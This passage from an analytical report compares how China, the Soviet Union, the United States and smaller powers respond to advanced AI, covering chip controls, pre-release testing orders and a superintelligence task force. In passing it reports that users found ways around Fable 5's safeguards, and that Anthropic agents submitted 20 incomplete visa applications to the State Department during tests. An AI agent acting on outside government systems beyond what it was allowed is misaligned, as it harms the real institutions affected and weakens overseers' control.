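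Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new limits on renting chips abroad. Beijing had threatened countermeasures, but its account of the meeting did not mention chips. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times (2026). By then The Straits Times was reporting that the governments had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident mechanism, a weaker commitment than September's promise to establish one.

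The next day Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go much further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put the 2024 statement in writing, but VOA notes that no written statement from Shenzhen contains the promise Bessent described.

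| Subject | What both governments have stated | What rests on one side's account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | It covers AI's risks and benefits, with a further round due by the end of November | The White House says both leaders adopted the term "super intelligence" |
| Incident channel | They agreed in September to establish one | American officials want alerts about threats to national security |
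| Testing before release | Nothing | Bessent expected the two sides to share methods |
| Military decisions | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed to involve humans in all military uses |

*中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, said that both sides had confirmed the November dialogue for the 27th, but by 3 December no public report had confirmed that the officials met. They may have met without announcing it, since China's commerce ministry made its statement about the September session four days after the trade talks that Huxiu dates to 20 September. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is still near enough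 to the United States to believe it can catch up.

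## How other states compare: the Soviet Union, the United States and smaller powers

Some of what China does about AI comes from its party-state, and some is what any government would do with a technology this powerful. Comparing China with other countries helps to separate the two. When the United States acts as China does, one-party rule can't be the main reason. The Soviet Union allows a comparison within a single political system, because it tried to catch up with the United States in two technologies and succeeded in only one.

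### The Soviet bomb

Stalin's spies told him about the American bomb project during the war, and Soviet physicists had a small laboratory from 1943. He treated the matter as urgent only after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he created a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. The committee could take people, factories and materials from any ministry. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The month before, the CIA had called mid-1953 the most probable date.

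Espionage gave the Soviet team a design that worked. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had ideas for a better bomb, but their leaders wanted certainty and had them build a copy of the American one first. The Soviet design, tested in 1951, was lighter and almost twice as powerful. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway thought that espionage saved the Soviet Union two or three years, and that without it the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952.

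The rest of the Soviet bomb project depended on state command and resources. In 1945 the Soviet Union had very little uranium. Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in occupied Germany, and the state then opened mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Prisoners built many of the plants, in a country that suffered a famine in 1946 and 1947. When the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained about Beria and argued for a cheaper Soviet route to the bomb, Stalin let him leave the committee and carried on as before.

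### Why the same approach failed with computers

Sergei Lebedev's team had a Soviet computer running in Kyiv by 1951, and his next one, in Moscow, was among the fastest in Europe. But Soviet factories made few computers, and many could not run each other's programs. In December 1967 the government decided to build a family of machines compatible with IBM's System/360, which had been on the market since the mid-1960s. The first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

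Chips followed the same pattern. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) describes a Soviet minister ordering engineers to copy an American chip exactly. Spies could bring home samples, but Soviet factories lacked the pure materials, precise machines and experience to make such chips reliably in large numbers. Western export controls made the missing materials and machines harder to buy.

Central command worked less well for computer networking. In the 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network to help run the planned economy. Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) shows that the finance ministry and the statistical administration fought over it until the Politburo approved only a much smaller version in 1970. Under Stalin, no minister would have dared to hold up the atomic bomb project this way. The two cases therefore differ in their leaders as well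 as their technologies, which makes them harder to compare.

| | Bomb | Computers and chips | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target move? | Slowly; an old design still deters | Yes, with every generation | Yes, every few months |
| What can a spy take? | A design | Samples and drawings | The finished model's weights |
| What remains hard? | Uranium and plutonium | Reliable mass production | Chips to run the model and build the next |
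| Who uses it? | The armed forces | The whole economy | Both |

Advanced AI resembles Soviet computing more than the Soviet bomb. A stolen model is closer to a finished product than any information Klaus Fuchs could pass to Moscow, but the state that steals it still needs chips. Stalin could solve his uranium shortage by sending soldiers and prisoners to mine more, but China can't get high-bandwidth memory that way because it mainly lacks skill and machines.

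The answer also depends on how much a state loses by being late. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme, so coming second was good enough for the Soviet Union. With AI, coming second would be safe only if superintelligence did not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

### The United States since 2024

The best-known proposal for an American mobilisation came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted the government to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long contracts and funding, but did not propose merging the AI laboratories. Two years later no such programme exists. The nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025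 to speed up science with the data and supercomputers of the national laboratories. Developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to it, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a partisan opinion piece. That is less than 1 per cent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

Claude Mythos changed American policy much more than the commission did. After Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, officials discussed vetting models before release, and an early draft of an executive order would have made this mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave the government 90 days of access to each model. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed the signing in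 late May, after inviting the heads of the AI companies. Trump signed the order on 2 June, with the access period cut to 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the final text as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

In his order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it even to trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

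Ten days later the Commerce Department showed how much pressure it could apply without one. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards that users had reportedly found ways around. The department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). DW reported that the order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

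On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says these steps amount to licensing. The centre is a left-leaning think tank critical of Trump, but the James Madison Institute, a free-market group, also warned that vetting could come to resemble Beijing's veto over AI products. Licensing is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It is harder to say whether it fits later models, because the administration finished its detailed rules in August but had not published them by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

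American law helps explain why the system looks improvised. Just Security argues that the president needed a statute to impose mandatory approval, and that courts would have stopped him if he had tried without one. He therefore combined a voluntary scheme with export powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. The scheme also has few outside checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake.

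Rivalry between departments also affected the outcome, much as Allison's bargaining model would predict. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played a large part in the order. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, officials then told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to stop similar work. Days later Trump put Lutnick in charge of the controls on Anthropic.

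### Stakes, promises and a task force

In early June 2026 NOTUS reported that US officials were discussing government shareholdings in AI companies (CNA, *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*). The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns might pay for a dividend to every household. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested the idea to Trump in 2025. Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are savings accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. By early July OpenAI had reportedly offered a stake and Anthropic had not, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

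The talks took place while China's state fund was negotiating its small investment in DeepSeek, as The Wire China also noted. State ownership is therefore not a specifically Chinese approach, although the two countries' aims differ. According to Thubron, in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, the American plans were mainly about sharing profits with the public, and Washington received no board seats when it took nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Critics still point out that a government with shares in a laboratory would profit from the models it is supposed to check.

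On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models, but the accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are the head of the consumer-protection and antitrust agency, a senior Pentagon technology official and the government's personnel chief.

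Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the Super Intelligence Force will not be a research laboratory and has 120 days to write a report, although its name suggests mobilisation and Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed services. Its first priority is learning what goes wrong at the companies. In mid-October it told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton said the next day that he was considering making such reports mandatory, after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

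The United States has shown none of the usual signs of mobilisation. American laboratories keep their own chips and staff, compete for customers and plan to sell shares. The pre-release testing model best describes Washington's domestic response, although security agencies fill the role the model assigns to regulators and rely on requests backed by threats. The strategic-rivalry model better fits its foreign policy. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and Washington keeps tightening limits on China's access to chips. The two policies can conflict. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign customers.

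### Did a democracy check dangerous abilities first?

From August 2023 China required companies to test chatbots before release, but mostly for political content. Democracies acted earlier than China on weapons and hacking risks. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that China's ministries proposed for export licences three years later. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor examine their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In late 2024 American and British government testers published the results of their joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic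 model's biological, hacking and software abilities. The first known comparable effort by the Chinese authorities, which covered a narrower range of dangers, began in July 2026.

The claim is therefore right about government testing, which the United States began roughly two years before China. Washington was probably also first to delay a model for security reasons, with GPT-5.6, though Chinese regulators could have done so without announcing it. But the claim is wrong if "adopted" means a legal duty to pass a test. The only binding American step, the export controls on Anthropic, came after Fable 5 was public and lasted less than three weeks. Neither country yet requires developers to prove that a model is not dangerous before releasing it.

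The order of events suggests that checks on dangerous AI abilities depend less on a country's type of government than on whether its own laboratories developed those abilities. Mythos was American, so American officials had to decide what to do with it while Chinese officials were still learning about it. Trump signed his order about two months after the announcement, and China issued its first binding rule six months after it.

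The federal framework, like China's filing system, covers models that are about to be released. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations in November 2026 for independent testing during training as well as before release, and for powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These proposals are not yet law. If legislators adopted them, California would have rules for research inside the laboratory that neither the US federal government nor China has.

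### Smaller powers

Most governments have no frontier AI laboratory and must buy their best chips abroad. Mobilisation isn't a useful option for them, because even pooling all their resources would leave them far behind. They have to decide instead whom to depend on and what to specialise in.

The United Arab Emirates chose to ally with the United States on AI. It has money and cheap energy, and a state institute in Abu Dhabi has trained its own Falcon models, but the country can't make advanced chips. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which had agreed to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers. In 2025 the US and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among its first users, and the US later approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to G42. The Emirates gained more computing power than it could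 have built alone. In return, it lets the US government decide how much it gets and which foreign partners it may have.

India has put more weight on adoption. Its cabinet approved a national AI mission in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission rents chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices and supports models that work in Indian languages. By late 2025 it offered about 38,000 chips. Even if each were as fast as an H100, together they would have less than half the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. That is too little to try to build frontier models, but enough to adapt models for farmers, courts and clinics. A country with many languages and few frontier researchers can gain most from these uses.

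South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so every large AI developer depends on Korean factories. In 2025 the government chose five teams to compete to build national models, and that October Nvidia promised more than 260,000 chips to Korean companies and public bodies. Its memory industry gives South Korea more bargaining power than India or the Emirates has, but American export controls apply to Korean memory bound for China, and Seoul can't easily ignore them while it relies on American chips and military protection.

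A country can also specialise in testing. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI security institute, according to LawAI (2026). Such an institute lets a government evaluate foreign models itself, as long as their developers grant access.

Four days after Germany's decision, the American controls on Anthropic showed why dependence worries these governments. Customers in allied countries lost a tool overnight because of a dispute they had no part in, and a legal-technology company with staff in Canada sued. Tran (2026) argues in *Who Can Change Course?* that a state can have full legal authority over a service and still be unable to leave its supplier, because staff would have to rewrite software, move data and learn a new system. A locally owned data centre does little to solve this if the models, chips or updates come from abroad.

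### What drives the response

Four features seem to explain much of the variation across these countries.

| | Distance from the frontier | Advanced chips | Leading laboratories | Who can block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | At the frontier | Controls most of the supply | A few, mostly closed | Courts, Congress, some states |
| China | Months behind | Too few | Many, mostly open-weight | Nobody outside the Party; ministries and provinces can delay |
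| South Korea | Further behind | Makes memory, buys processors | Several national contenders | Parliament and courts; Washington on chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Further behind | Buys with American approval | A few with state support | Washington on chips |
| India | Further behind | Buys abroad | Young start-ups | Parliament and courts; foreign suppliers |

A country's distance from the AI frontier affects what its government fears. The leading country is the first to encounter a dangerous model, so it has a reason to restrain one before others do. A close follower worries about both accidents and falling behind. Countries far behind care mainly about keeping access. The Soviet atomic bomb project shows that a large gap can also lead a country to mobilise, but only when its leaders see the gap as a threat to the state's survival and have a proven design to work towards.

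How a state can respond to advanced AI depends on its control of chips. The United States can slow a rival by refusing to sell it chips. China has to ration chips, smuggle them, rent them or wait for its own factories to make them. A country with neither chips nor a speciality of its own has to accept its supplier's conditions.

**The number of laboratories** affects how a government gives instructions. Trump could gather executives from most of the important American AI companies in one room and ask for a promise. *China's AI Policies*, an unfinished draft by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts the organisations that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. Fifteen were Chinese, four American and eight from elsewhere. The count leaves out closed models, so it understates American strength, but it shows how many developers China would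 have to supervise. With so many, standard filings and published thresholds are more practical than phone calls. A concentrated industry would be easier both to restrain and to mobilise so, judging by industry structure alone, the United States may be better placed than China for a national project.

Who can veto a response determines how long it lasts. American officials can act within 90 minutes, but a court, a new Congress or the same officials can reverse their decisions within weeks. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so even a united party would need 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to pass an AI law that Trump opposed. Xi faces no such vote, and no court could cancel his order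 to mobilise or to halt a training run, though ministries might carry it out slowly or badly. This is probably the largest difference China's political system makes, because a mistaken decision at the top would be harder for anyone else to correct.
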